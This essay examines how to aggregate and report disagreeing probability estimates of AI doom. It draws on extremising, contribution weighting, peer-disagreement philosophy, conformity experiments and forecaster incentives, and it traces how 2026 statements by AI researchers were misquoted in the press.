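Extremising pushes an aggregate away from 50% or, more precisely, according to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, away from a prior probability. The main reason to do this is that each person may hold only part of the evidence. If two forecasters start at 50% and each finds a different clue that triples the odds, both will say 75%, so their average will be 75%. Someone with both clues would say 90%.

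*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) adds that random errors near the ends of the scale push averages towards 50%. Someone who should say 98% can err upwards by at most two points, but downwards by far more. This bias doesn't affect the median, and arguably doesn't affect the average of log-odds either. It matters little for a team whose estimates run from 20% to 70%.

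A simple way to extremise is to multiply the log-odds of the aggregate by a number above 1. With a multiplier of 1.5, the aggregate that includes Nina's estimate falls from 48% to 47%, and the one without it rises from 55% to 57%. Including her estimate now changes the direction of the adjustment as well as its starting point, and the gap between the two aggregates grows from seven points to about ten.

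That is odd, since nothing about doom makes 50% a natural starting point. If the team starts from a prior of 5%, the same multiplier raises 48% to 79% and 55% to 85%, because both aggregates are far above the prior. A team would have to agree on a prior before it could extremise, but different priors may be the main reason its members disagree. In the theoretical setting of *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert* (2021), extremising helps if the person combining the forecasts knows the prior, but no method does substantially better than averaging if that person knows only the forecasts.

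According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of team members who work closely together needs little extremising, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. The members of a team that has spent a year writing one scenario already share most of their evidence, so their agreement shouldn't make anyone much more confident than each of them already is.

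### Weighting members by what they have contributed

The fairest rule would weight Nina's forecast by her past contributions. Budescu and Chen (2014) developed a method for this in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*. For each past event a person forecast, they compare the crowd's score with that person's forecast included and without it, then average the differences across events. Anyone with a negative average gets no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to their contribution.

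They tried it on 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten events in politics, business, military affairs and similar fields. To keep the test fair, they predicted each event with weights that they had calculated from the others. The scores run from 0 to 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 75:

| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weighted by contribution to the crowd | 88.3 |
| Plain mean | 83.7 |
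| Weighted by each person's own past accuracy | 77.4 |

Contribution weighting closed 28% of the gap between the plain mean's score and a perfect score. Weighting people by their own accuracy did worse than weighting everyone equally. Budescu and Chen explain that forecasters tend to be right and wrong together, so their individual scores hardly distinguish them. The contribution measure identifies people who were right when most of the crowd was wrong. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament.

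Their second study provides direct evidence that poor forecasters can help. It used a European Central Bank survey of professional inflation forecasters. Of the 76 who had made at least ten predictions, 15 scored worse than they would have by spreading the probability evenly over all the possible ranges, yet on average they improved the crowd's forecast. These 15 tended to do well in some periods and badly in others. Another 39 scored badly and made the crowd's forecast worse, so a forecaster with a bad record was still more likely to harm the forecast than improve it.

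A team can't apply this method to doom, because no forecast of doom has resolved. The nearest substitute is to calculate contributions on short-range questions about AI, but there is reason to doubt that these carry over. The same professionals also forecast economic growth, and 41% of them helped the crowd on either inflation or growth but not both. The figure would be about 50% if the two abilities were unrelated. Carrying over from next year's AI test results to human extinction is a much bigger step than from inflation to growth.

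A team might judge its members' forecasts by the quality of their written reasons instead of by their track records. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* tested this by ranking the forecasts on each question by quality and keeping only the best third or two thirds. But the correlation between a forecast's quality rating and its accuracy was only about 0.15 to 0.17, which is too weak to decide whether to count one colleague's forecast. With doom, the person rating the reasons will also already have a view about which ones are good.

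### Samotsvety's forecasts in 2022

The forecasting group Samotsvety published its estimates of AI risk in 2022. Eleven members gave the probability that a misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before sufficiently advanced AI. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, almost six units of log-odds. To combine them, Lifland, who belongs to the group, dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine, which gave 25%. His own estimate was 35%.

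Trimming made little difference because it removed a number at each end. If he dropped 3% and 91.5%, putting them back would give about 27%. The lowest forecaster would have mattered more if he had kept everyone, because removing only the 3% would raise that 27% to about 32%.

The group's membership affected the forecast more than the trimming rule did. Worried about in-group bias, Lifland calculated a separate figure for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. It was 14%, which is 0.7 units of log-odds below the main figure, about seven times the effect of trimming. On a broader question about the probability of existential catastrophe from AI if someone develops AGI by 2070, the whole group's figure was 38% and the five members' was 23%. Five people is a very small sample, and each of their figures rests on only three answers if Lifland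 also dropped the highest and lowest. But both gaps are in the direction one would expect if people worried about AI were more likely to join such groups.

The members' errors were probably correlated too. Most of them had at least skimmed Joe Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and the group had discussed it section by section at weekly meetings. If the correlation were 0.6, eleven members would be worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. That makes it less strange that Lifland said he would give even more weight to single forecasts from people with great judgement who had spent a very long time on AI risk. However, Carlsmith was one of the two people Lifland named, and Carlsmith's report had already shaped the group's answers, so averaging his forecast with the group's would partly count his views twice.

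## Whether the lowest estimator should move towards the team

Averaging a team's estimates treats each one as fixed, but a member who learns that all her colleagues disagree with her may change hers first. Someone at 20% whose colleague says 70% can keep her estimate, move halfway to his or adopt it. Philosophers discuss this choice as the problem of peer disagreement, where a peer is someone you think is as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree.

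### Splitting the difference

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal-weight view, on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend watch horse races together and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If you could reasonably be 70% sure you were right each time, then after twenty disagreements you would be about 95% sure that you had been right in most of them, without learning the result of any race. You would have concluded that you were the better judge just because she disagreed with you, which Elga calls absurd.

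Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should now think the two answers are about equally likely. He thinks two weather forecasters with the same data and equally good Brier scores should also move towards each other if one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%.

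Christensen gives a case against saying that both estimates are reasonable and everyone can keep their own. Two doctors study the same patient, and each gives 65% to a different diagnosis. If one doctor's diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment, it seems wrong for him to order it while admitting that the evidence supports his colleague's diagnosis equally well. Someone who advises a government on AI is in a similar position. She can't recommend a policy on the grounds that doom is only 20% likely while granting that 70% is just as reasonable an estimate.

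If Alexander and Kokotajlo regard each other as peers and average their log-odds, both end up at 43%. If Alexander gives Kokotajlo double weight for being the better forecaster, he ends up at 53%, and goes from thinking doom unlikely to thinking it slightly more likely than not.

Averaging simplifies Elga's view. He thinks the weight you give someone's opinion should depend on how likely you thought each of you was to be right before you considered the question, given what you know about the circumstances. If your friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day is hot, you should trust her less. Alexander could likewise give Kokotajlo less than equal weight if he thinks that people who already fear AI are more likely to join such teams.

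Elga also has to explain why his view doesn't make everyone agnostic about politics. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the care of terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion and need not move to the middle.

Under Elga's rule, Alexander has to move a long way towards Kokotajlo because he shares much of Kokotajlo's picture of the future. He would give far less weight to someone like LeCun, who rejects that picture. A whole team could follow the rule, defer to one another and hardly move towards anyone outside. If they had all made the same mistake, the rule would do little to correct it. Elga still recommends listening to opponents' arguments with an open mind, since his rule covers only how far the bare fact of disagreement should move you.

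### When someone has misread the evidence

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal-weight view ignores the evidence itself. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One says 20% and the other says 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, so the person who read the evidence correctly has to move as far as the person who misread it. Or suppose the evidence supports 30%, but they say 70% and 90%. They settle on 80%, which is reasonable on the equal-weight view, though neither of them had a good reason for a high number.

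In 2005 Kelly doubted that people who already have all of a colleague's evidence need to revise their view when they learn the colleague's opinion. He later softened this position. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof, shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and hears from each that it is unsound. She should become less confident, because she knows she can make mistakes without noticing. On his later view, the original evidence and other people's opinions both count, and how much each counts varies from case to case.

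When the two estimates are 20% and 70%, Kelly's view implies that Alexander should end up between 20% and 43% if the evidence supports 20%, and above 43% if it supports 70%. To know which case he is in, he would have to settle the original disagreement, and each man already thinks his own reading of the evidence is right. Kelly's view is more plausible than equal weight, but it is harder to use.

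Kelly also argues that the equal-weight view works only if any body of evidence supports exactly one probability, which in Bayesian terms means there is only one rational prior. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration seemed to differ mainly in their priors. If more than one prior is reasonable, neither side has to change its estimate just because the other disagrees, though neither can accuse the other of irrationality.

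Another objection to the equal-weight view is that, by its own standard, its supporters should lower their confidence in it because many philosophers reject it (Weatherson 2013, *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*). Someone who is 90% sure of the view and meets a peer who is 10% sure would have to drop to 50%.

### What Aumann's theorem requires

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's number, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. To explain why this works, Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call a person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

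When two people combine their evidence, the resulting estimate need not fall between their individual ones. Suppose Alexander and Kokotajlo both began at 5% and then found independent evidence. Alexander would need evidence of 4.75 to 1 to reach 20%, and Kokotajlo would need about 44 to 1 to reach 70%. Combining the evidence gives 92%. Alexander's 20% is low for the team, but it is four times the starting point, so it should make Kokotajlo more worried. If they had both begun at 50% and reached the same individual estimates, the combined figure would be 37%. Even ideal reasoners can't work out the right compromise without knowing where they started.

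Real teams don't meet the theorem's conditions. The full-time members of the AI 2027 team worked together for about nine months and must have shared most of their evidence. People with the same prior and the same evidence would reach the same estimate, so large gaps on such a team suggest that their priors differ or that someone has misjudged the evidence. The proof also requires each person to be certain that the other updates exactly as probability theory prescribes, and few people could be that sure of a colleague.

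### The argument for deferring

There is a more practical argument for moving, which doesn't need perfect reasoners. Take Nina, the invented forecaster who says 20% while her four teammates say 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%:

1. Nina's teammates forecast better than she does.
2. They have thought about AI doom for longer.
3. They reached their estimates separately, so they don't share their errors.
4. So Nina should move most of the way to their estimate.

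Her teammates' better forecasting records would be a good reason for Nina to defer to them on next year's elections, but nobody has shown that such records predict accuracy about AI doom. That weakens the case for giving her teammates extra weight, but if the records aren't evidence either way, she should still treat them as peers.

People who have thought about AI risk for a long time don't agree on a number that the lowest estimator could defer to. In the older survey of people working on long-term AI risk, the median answer was 80% among staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 10% among everyone else, though all of them had presumably thought about it a great deal. People who study a danger full time also tend to meet more arguments for worrying than against.

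The weakest claim is that the teammates don't share their errors. Elga accepts that 99 peers who have *independently* reached an answer should easily outweigh your own view. But Kelly cites G. A. Cohen, who observed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted a distinction between two types of truth, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen didn't believe this was a coincidence. If students believe something because their teacher does, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion.

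If everyone's errors are independent and everyone is equally accurate, Nina should average all five log-odds, which gives 47%. If her teammates' errors correlate with one another at 0.6, but not with hers, their four estimates count as about 1.4 independent ones, and she should go to 39%. If all four are repeating one opinion, she should go to 36%. So she should move a long way in every case, but much less if her teammates' errors are correlated.

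### Alexander's standoff

Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 why he doesn't move towards the team. He knows he is ignorant about alignment but can't correct for it by deferring, because most alignment specialists are on one side, while most ordinary people, most other AI experts and common sense are on the other, and he gives the two sides "about equal evidentiary value". But he mostly defers to his former teammates on when AI will arrive. He attributes part of his preference for Lifland's later dates to "cowardly Outside View reasons", meaning that he is influenced by what other people think and not only by their arguments.

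But if two groups of experts deserve equal weight and you know that you are ignorant, your estimate should be somewhere between theirs. Keeping your estimate makes sense only if it is already there. As a rough check, the AI researchers' published median of 5% and the safety leaders' 25% average to about 12% in log-odds. For the average to be 20%, the safety leaders' estimate would have to be about 54%. The surveys asked different questions, and Alexander was weighing opinions about how hard alignment is, so this check doesn't show that his 20% is too high.

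A commenter on Sempere's essay about selection effects described a different habit, "defer at a discount". The commenter finds the arguments of people who know a lot about AI and have high estimates fairly persuasive, and arrives at a lower but still middling probability. They then reduce it to near 5% because they worry about how those people came to their views.

Discounting uses the experts' knowledge while accounting for how they were recruited, but nothing determines the size of the discount. Another commenter asked why anyone would stop at 1 in 20 rather than go to 1 in 1,000, and suspected that 5% often just means "can't rule it out". Discounting could also encourage exaggeration, as the original commenter admitted. If listeners divide a speaker's odds by four, a speaker who believes 20% has to say 50% to convince them of 20%. The second commenter hadn't seen this happen.

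A listener may also discount an expert's estimate twice. If the expert has already lowered it because most people disagree with her, a listener who lowers it again for the same reason ends up too low. To avoid this, the listener needs to know whether she has already adjusted for the disagreement.

### Two numbers instead of one

Forecasters distinguish independent impressions from all-things-considered views. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* defines the first as a belief formed without deferring to other people's beliefs. Such a belief can take account of their reasons, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. An all-things-considered view also gives weight to what other people believe. On the blog Overcoming Bias, a commenter called Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted name for people's opinions "before they factored in the opinions of the others".

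Alexander put AI extinction at 33% in 2023, then lowered his estimate to "20 - 25%" after reading the tournament's forecasts. If he had averaged his view with the superforecasters' 0.38% in log-odds, giving each equal weight, his estimate would have fallen to about 4%. He gave theirs a weight of roughly 8% to 14%. His 33% is therefore closer to an independent impression, and his 20% is closer to an all-things-considered view. Nobody has said which sort of number Kokotajlo's 70% is. If it is an independent impression, the right comparison is with Alexander's 33%, and the gap between them is about a third smaller in log-odds than if the comparison is with 20%.

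Mixing the two kinds of number damages a team's forecast. The mean of Nina's team is 48%. Suppose she moves from 20% to 48% out of modesty before the team averages its estimates, and nobody else moves. The mean rises to 53.6%, close to the 55% it would be without her, because her colleagues' views count once through their own numbers and again through hers. Her original estimate has a weight of only 4%.

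If all five move to 48%, the mean stays the same but the spread disappears. A reader then can't tell whether they reached 48% separately or by compromise, and may mistake a badly divided team for a confident one.

Things get worse if the members defer to a leader. Suppose the other four adopt the leader's 70% estimate, and an outsider at 10% gives each of the five the same weight as herself. She moves to 58%. She would have moved to 39% if the four had kept their original estimates, and to 34% if she had known that the five answers were one person's opinion.

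People can reach this sort of false agreement even when each of them reasons correctly. Suppose people announce in turn whether they think a claim is true, and each has a private clue that is right two times in three. If the first two say "true", the third should say "true" even if her own clue points the other way, since two clues outweigh one. The fourth person and everyone after her are in the same position. This is called an information cascade. A hundred people may agree based on only two clues, and the chance that they are wrong is one in five. If they had written down their clues separately and counted them, that chance would be under one in a thousand.

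Stating probabilities helps, since a hesitant "67%" gives readers more information than "true". But readers can work out what someone learned only if they know how much she had already deferred to others. The simplest remedy is for her to report her estimate both before and after deferring. Nina might say "20% by my own reasoning, about 40% once I allow for my colleagues' views". The team can then average everyone's first number without counting anyone's view twice. Nina should usually use the 40% for her own decisions, because the team's mean has a smaller squared error than a typical member's estimate.

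It isn't always possible to subtract other people's influence. Elga's example is the actress Jennifer Lopez. You can probably work out what you would think of her without the tabloids, but not what you would think of her if you didn't know that humans have bodies, because too many of your other beliefs depend on that one. Alexander can set aside the 2022 tournament because he had written down a number beforehand, but he can't easily set aside a decade of reading people who worry about AI.

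### Groups that see one another's estimates

Experiments show that people's estimates converge when they see others' numbers, though the effect on accuracy varies. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. The researchers paid them for accuracy and didn't let them talk. After each round, the students saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and nothing for the rest.

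Seeing other people's numbers greatly reduced the spread of the estimates without significantly reducing the group's error. The truth often ended up near the edge of the group's range, where someone looking for advice would be less likely to expect it. The students also became more confident, with little reason to. The small improvement was partly luck. Most people guessed too low, and a few huge guesses made the arithmetic average they saw far too high, so seeing it pulled them in the right direction.

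These students exchanged numbers without reasons, so the experiment is better evidence about deference than about discussion. It also used only one type of question. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a model that reproduces results like these, and concludes that whether influence helps depends on how diverse and how accurate the group is at the start.

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked people in an online experiment to estimate quantities such as the calories in food. Groups became more accurate when influence was spread evenly, and less accurate when a few central people influenced everyone else. Groups with evenly spread influence improved because their more accurate members changed their answers less, so the average moved towards those members' answers. A later experiment on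 financial forecasts didn't reproduce the improvement in the group's average.

This mechanism could help or harm a team discussing doom. If Nina moves 80% of the way to the mean each time she and the colleague at 70% compare numbers, and he moves only 20% of the way, they eventually agree on 60%. This helps the team if he moves less because he knows more. But there is no evidence that stubborn people are more accurate about doom, and the team may end up with the views of its least flexible member.

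Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on both the network and how the first estimates are distributed. A team with a prominent leader therefore has reason to collect everyone's number before the leader gives his, but can't assume that his influence would make the forecast worse.

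### What a dissenter does for a discussion

A low estimate can also help by changing what the team talks about. In 2006 the psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, and divided the information so that nobody could identify the best one without pooling it. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even when no member started with the right answer, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensely.

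So Nina could improve her team's reasoning even if 20% is wrong. But the hiring groups could find the correct answer by sharing their information. With AI doom, the missing information may not exist yet, and people in the 2023 collaboration argued for weeks and hardly changed their estimates.

Some organisations try to get the same benefit by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority whatever she believes. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with sincere dissent in 2001 and found that a real dissenter stimulated the group's thinking more than any of three versions of the devil's advocate role. If Nina adopts the team's number and then agrees to argue for the low one, she becomes a devil's advocate. She does more for the discussion by telling her colleagues that she still gets 20% when she works it out herself, even if she bets at 40%.

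## What it costs to state a low or a high number

If Nina tells her colleagues that she still gets 20%, they may decide that she hasn't understood the danger, while outsiders who hear the same number may decide that she is a crank. Anyone who expects such reactions has a reason to state a number she doesn't believe. Part of the spread in published estimates may therefore come from the audiences people have in mind.

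Kokotajlo and Alexander both seemed to expect a reaction when they gave their figures. Kokotajlo introduced his 70% as infamous, and Patel answered, "Oh, wait, really?" Alexander gave 20%, then warned that "people are going to freak out when I say this" before explaining that AIs might turn out aligned by default. He expected people who consider that very unlikely to say he worried too little.

Most other audiences would accuse him of the opposite. His 20% is four times the 5% that the median published AI researcher gave in 2023, and more than fifty times the median among superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. It would have been slightly low at the February 2026 meeting of safety leaders, where the median was 25%.

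### Rounding to a number that sounds right

Alexander has explained that he first gave his round figure of 20% when he didn't think a pause in AI development was realistic. By 2026 he saw a 40% chance that the US and China would agree on a well-designed pause in time. If such a pause removed all the danger, his estimate should have fallen to 0.6 × 20%, or 12%.

He kept it at 20%, partly because he thinks pauses are more likely in futures that would have gone well anyway, and partly because a pause mostly delays the danger. But he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that his real figure was probably a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below 20% with the possibility of one. He rounded both because "the haters and losers get mad if you offer excessively specific probabilities like 18%". He conceded that he might be too attached to a number with "socially useful properties", such as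 not sounding too high or too low.

The rounding is small. If "a few points" means three, his figures are 23% without a pause and 17% overall, each about 0.2 units of log-odds from 20%. He and Kokotajlo are 2.2 units apart. But a reader who sees only "20%" can't tell that his figures imply a lower risk in futures with a pause, which a government would want to know. With a 40% chance of a pause, the risk in those futures must be about 8%, because 0.6 × 23% + 0.4 × 8% = 17%. The pause doesn't cause all of that difference, since he expects pauses in luckier futures.

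Attachment to a number could matter more than rounding. Alexander said "20 - 25%" in 2023, "more like 20%" in 2025 and 20% in 2026, while AI improved quickly and he came to think a pause fairly likely. His estimate may have stayed about the same because good and bad news cancelled out, or because he was attached to a comfortable number, and he doesn't claim to know which.

Other people may have stopped at a number that someone respectable had already used. One participant in the 2022 tournament suspected that others stayed below Toby Ord's 10% because they saw it as the "doomer" opinion and "didn't want to go above it and be even crazier". This is one person's guess about other people's motives. The experts' median was 3%, so this reluctance could have lowered the estimates of only the minority whose honest answer was above 10%. Some of that minority gave high estimates anyway, since about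 one forecaster in twenty gave 37% or more.

One blogger openly adjusted an estimate because it sounded wrong. After assigning probabilities to eleven claims that together lead to doom, the blogger got 37.5%, thought it "far too high", and applied corrections for bias that lowered it to 3.38%. That is a change of 2.8 units, more than the gap between Alexander and Kokotajlo. Because the blogger published both numbers, readers can undo the correction if they disagree with it. A year later, the blogger's estimate was 17.42%.

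### Why a forecaster might copy

Economists have studied forecasters who care about their reputations. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990) modelled why a manager would follow other managers against his own judgement. In their model, skilled managers tend to notice the same things, so a manager who agrees with his peers looks skilled. If they all turn out to be wrong, observers can blame bad luck that would have fooled anybody.

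In a similar example, Ann and Bob are analysts who each have a 50% chance of being skilled. Skilled analysts all read the evidence the same way and are right 80% of the time, while unskilled ones guess and are right half the time. Ann announces that there will be no serious AI accident in the next five years, but Bob reads the evidence as pointing to one. Since they are equally likely to be skilled, their readings cancel out, and Bob now thinks the chance of an accident is 50%.

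If observers take both statements at face value, this is how likely they will think it that Bob is skilled once the five years are over:

| | Bob agreed with Ann | Bob disagreed with Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Bob was right | 65% | 53% |
| Bob was wrong | 46% | 13% |

Being wrong alone is far worse for Bob than being wrong along with Ann. He also gets less credit for being right alone than for being right with her, because observers know that two skilled analysts would have agreed. His expected reputation is about 56% if he copies Ann and about 33% if he says what he thinks. So he copies her, and observers who understand his position learn nothing from his answer.

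The pressure to agree remains when nobody can check the forecast, as with extinction. Observers would put the chance that Bob is skilled at 60% if he agrees with Ann and 33% if he disagrees. The model assumes that skilled people agree, but skilled people disagree about AI doom, as Hinton and LeCun do. A forecaster is more likely to be judged by whether she agrees with the people her audience already respects, which would push estimates together within each camp and leave the camps far apart.

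People can also copy others' estimates for innocent reasons. The biology expert in the 2022 tournament had nothing to contribute on AI and so went along with everyone else's predictions. Someone who knows little about a subject is often right to copy.

### Why a forecaster might exaggerate

Some forecasters gain by standing out. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) that when only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, forecasters' predictions differ more than their beliefs do.

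Suppose ten pundits all believe there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident this year, and reporters will interview only the one whose number turns out closest, drawing lots if there is a tie. If all ten say 20%, each has a one in ten chance of the interview. A pundit who says 19% gets the interview if there is no accident, so her chance is 80%. The others then have a reason to go lower than she did, so the pundits stop giving the number they believe.

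The contest reaches equilibrium when eight pundits say 0% and two say 100%. The eight share an 80% chance of winning and the two share a 20% chance, so each pundit has a one in ten chance, and anyone who switched would do worse. All ten believe the probability is 20%, which is also the average of their stated numbers, but none of them says 20%. A journalist who compared the numbers would report that the pundits' estimates are as far apart as possible.

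Competition for attention is somewhat like this contest, though nobody's incentives are quite that crude. Harford describes Roger Babson, one of the first economic forecasters, whose Newtonian methods didn't work especially well but who prospered by heavily advertising his more successful predictions. A forecaster who makes bold predictions and advertises the ones that come true can do better than one who is always nearly right.

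Ottaviani and Sørensen also considered forecasters who want a reputation for being well informed. If listeners take forecasts at face value, these forecasters shift theirs towards what the listeners already expected. If listeners know about this temptation, they aren't fooled, and the forecasts become vague rather than biased. A round 20% or a figure such as "more than 10%" fits this pattern, though people also give vague numbers because their beliefs are vague.

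### What one ally changes

The economists' forecasters conform because they benefit from it, but Solomon Asch showed that people will conform without being paid to, even about something they can see for themselves. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments in which a college student sat with a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others worked for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The students being tested went along with the wrong answer in about 37% of those 12 rounds, though roughly a quarter of them never did.

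Many of those students didn't believe what they said. In a version where the student wrote his answers down while the others spoke, he gave in only about a third as often.

A single ally had nearly as much effect. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, students made about a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. If that ally joined the majority halfway through, the errors came back in full. In one variation, students' errors fell to 9% even though the ally picked a line that was further from the truth than the majority's choice.

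That last result bears on a team's lowest estimator. If Nina says 20%, a colleague who believes 40% may find it easier to say so, even if he thinks she is badly wrong. If she later adopts the team's number, he may become less willing to give his own. She would then have affected the team's forecast by changing what other people were willing to say, and comparing the forecast with and without her estimate can't detect that effect.

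Asch's results may not carry over fully to discussions of AI doom, where people can't see the right answer as his students could, and often work with friends rather than mostly facing strangers. Rod Bond and Peter Smith also found, in a 1996 review of 133 experiments of this type, that Americans had become less likely to conform since the 1950s. Still, the version with written answers gives a team another reason to collect everyone's number before anyone speaks.

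### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, made the clearest recent claim that people who work on AI understate their fears in public. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a thread on X, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press "to sound sensible", but admit to him in private that they are afraid.

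Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, but that he considers the risk from present models low. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

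Marks's remark supports Coxon's, but neither man gave figures or named any executives in those statements, so outsiders can't measure the gap between public and private views. Coxon's broadest claim, that the people building AI believe it could kill us all, is also hard to reconcile with his own thread, where he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". His account fits Anthropic better than the industry as a whole.

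The thread contained no probability. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% can truthfully say that AI "could" kill everyone, and so can someone who puts the risk at 90%. Hubinger's reply was the first statement in the exchange that let a sceptic disagree about how likely that is.

Hinton was asked about the figure that same week on the BBC programme Newsnight. According to International Business Times, he agreed that it was not unreasonable to put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years at 10%, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Harford's shorter version leaves out the ten-year time frame. But Hinton was judging someone else's figure. In August he had put his own at 10% to 20% on CNN, and said that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports.

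### How the numbers changed on the way

Several reporters and commentators altered these statements while passing them on, sometimes in the same article that quoted them correctly:

- **The deadline.** The Los Angeles Times was not the only publication to bring Hubinger's deadline forward. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger accurately and then describes his estimate as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) has three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", though Hubinger had given himself ten years. If the risk were constant, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.
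- **The speaker.** Hubinger wrote "I personally think". NDTV printed his reply under the heading "Anthropic's Response", and the author Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, put the whole company in his title. The company itself hadn't immediately replied to the Associated Press, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).
- **The group.** International Business Times shortened Coxon's "many executives and senior researchers" to "executives", which dropped both the "many" and the researchers.
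- **The event.** Shendruk defines p(doom) as human extinction and lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. Scribner gives the same range as his estimate of a "catastrophic outcome", which is a broader event.
- **The size.** Shendruk turned "more than 10%" into a one in ten chance, the only one of these changes that makes the estimate sound milder.

Anyone who has seen an estimate misquoted has a reason to adjust the next one they give. A careful speaker might round down so that a headline does less damage, or refuse to give a figure. The public would then hear mostly from people who don't mind being misquoted.

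### The price of a high number

People who state high numbers face the charge of hype. The Associated Press noted that AI companies have sometimes played up the technology's danger, and that sceptics see this as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated the charge by writing that his warning was not a marketing stunt. He then told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

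Similarly, when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company, although he believed that refusing would cost him his shares. Alexander told Patel that this was an "incredibly strong sign of honesty and competence".

Giving up money is good evidence of honesty, because a person who didn't believe the warning would have kept the shares. It is weak evidence of competence, since a sincere person can be wrong by any amount. It also doesn't make an opinion a disclosure. Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he told the same interviewer that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was worried about what the company would do as the pressure to race grew.

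Hype is also a poor explanation for a company's high numbers, because exaggerating the danger to impress investors invites regulation. The day after Coxon's thread, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and cited the fears of "the very people building this technology".

People who state high numbers are also ridiculed. The Information titled an article *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, and Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and compared it with religious prophecies of the end of the world, all of which have so far been wrong. The ridicule will probably continue for as long as everyone survives. Someone who says 20% by 2100 and lives to 2100 will look foolish to many people, even though he thought survival was more likely.

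People also suspect that specialists have a stake in the danger being real. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten joked that those whose careers depend on existential risk must predict catastrophe to "keep food on the table", then said he wasn't quite that cynical. The same argument applies to people at AI companies, who need customers and regulators to feel safe. Because it discredits both sides equally, it can't be used to judge which number is nearer the truth.

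### The price of a low number

Someone who gives a low number mainly loses credibility with people who worry about AI doom, who may conclude that he hasn't done the reading. Alexander reacted to the tournament in roughly this way. He wrote in 2023 that he felt tempted to defer to the experts in the abstract, but that when he heard the sceptics' arguments, they were "the same dumb arguments" he rolled his eyes at from other people. Two years later, he had the lowest estimate on his team and expected others to react that way to him.

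If a forecaster who gives a low number works for an AI company or owns shares in one, people will also suspect him of protecting his job or investment. Even if he has neither, his figure will reassure companies that want to avoid regulation, and they may quote it without the conditions he attached.

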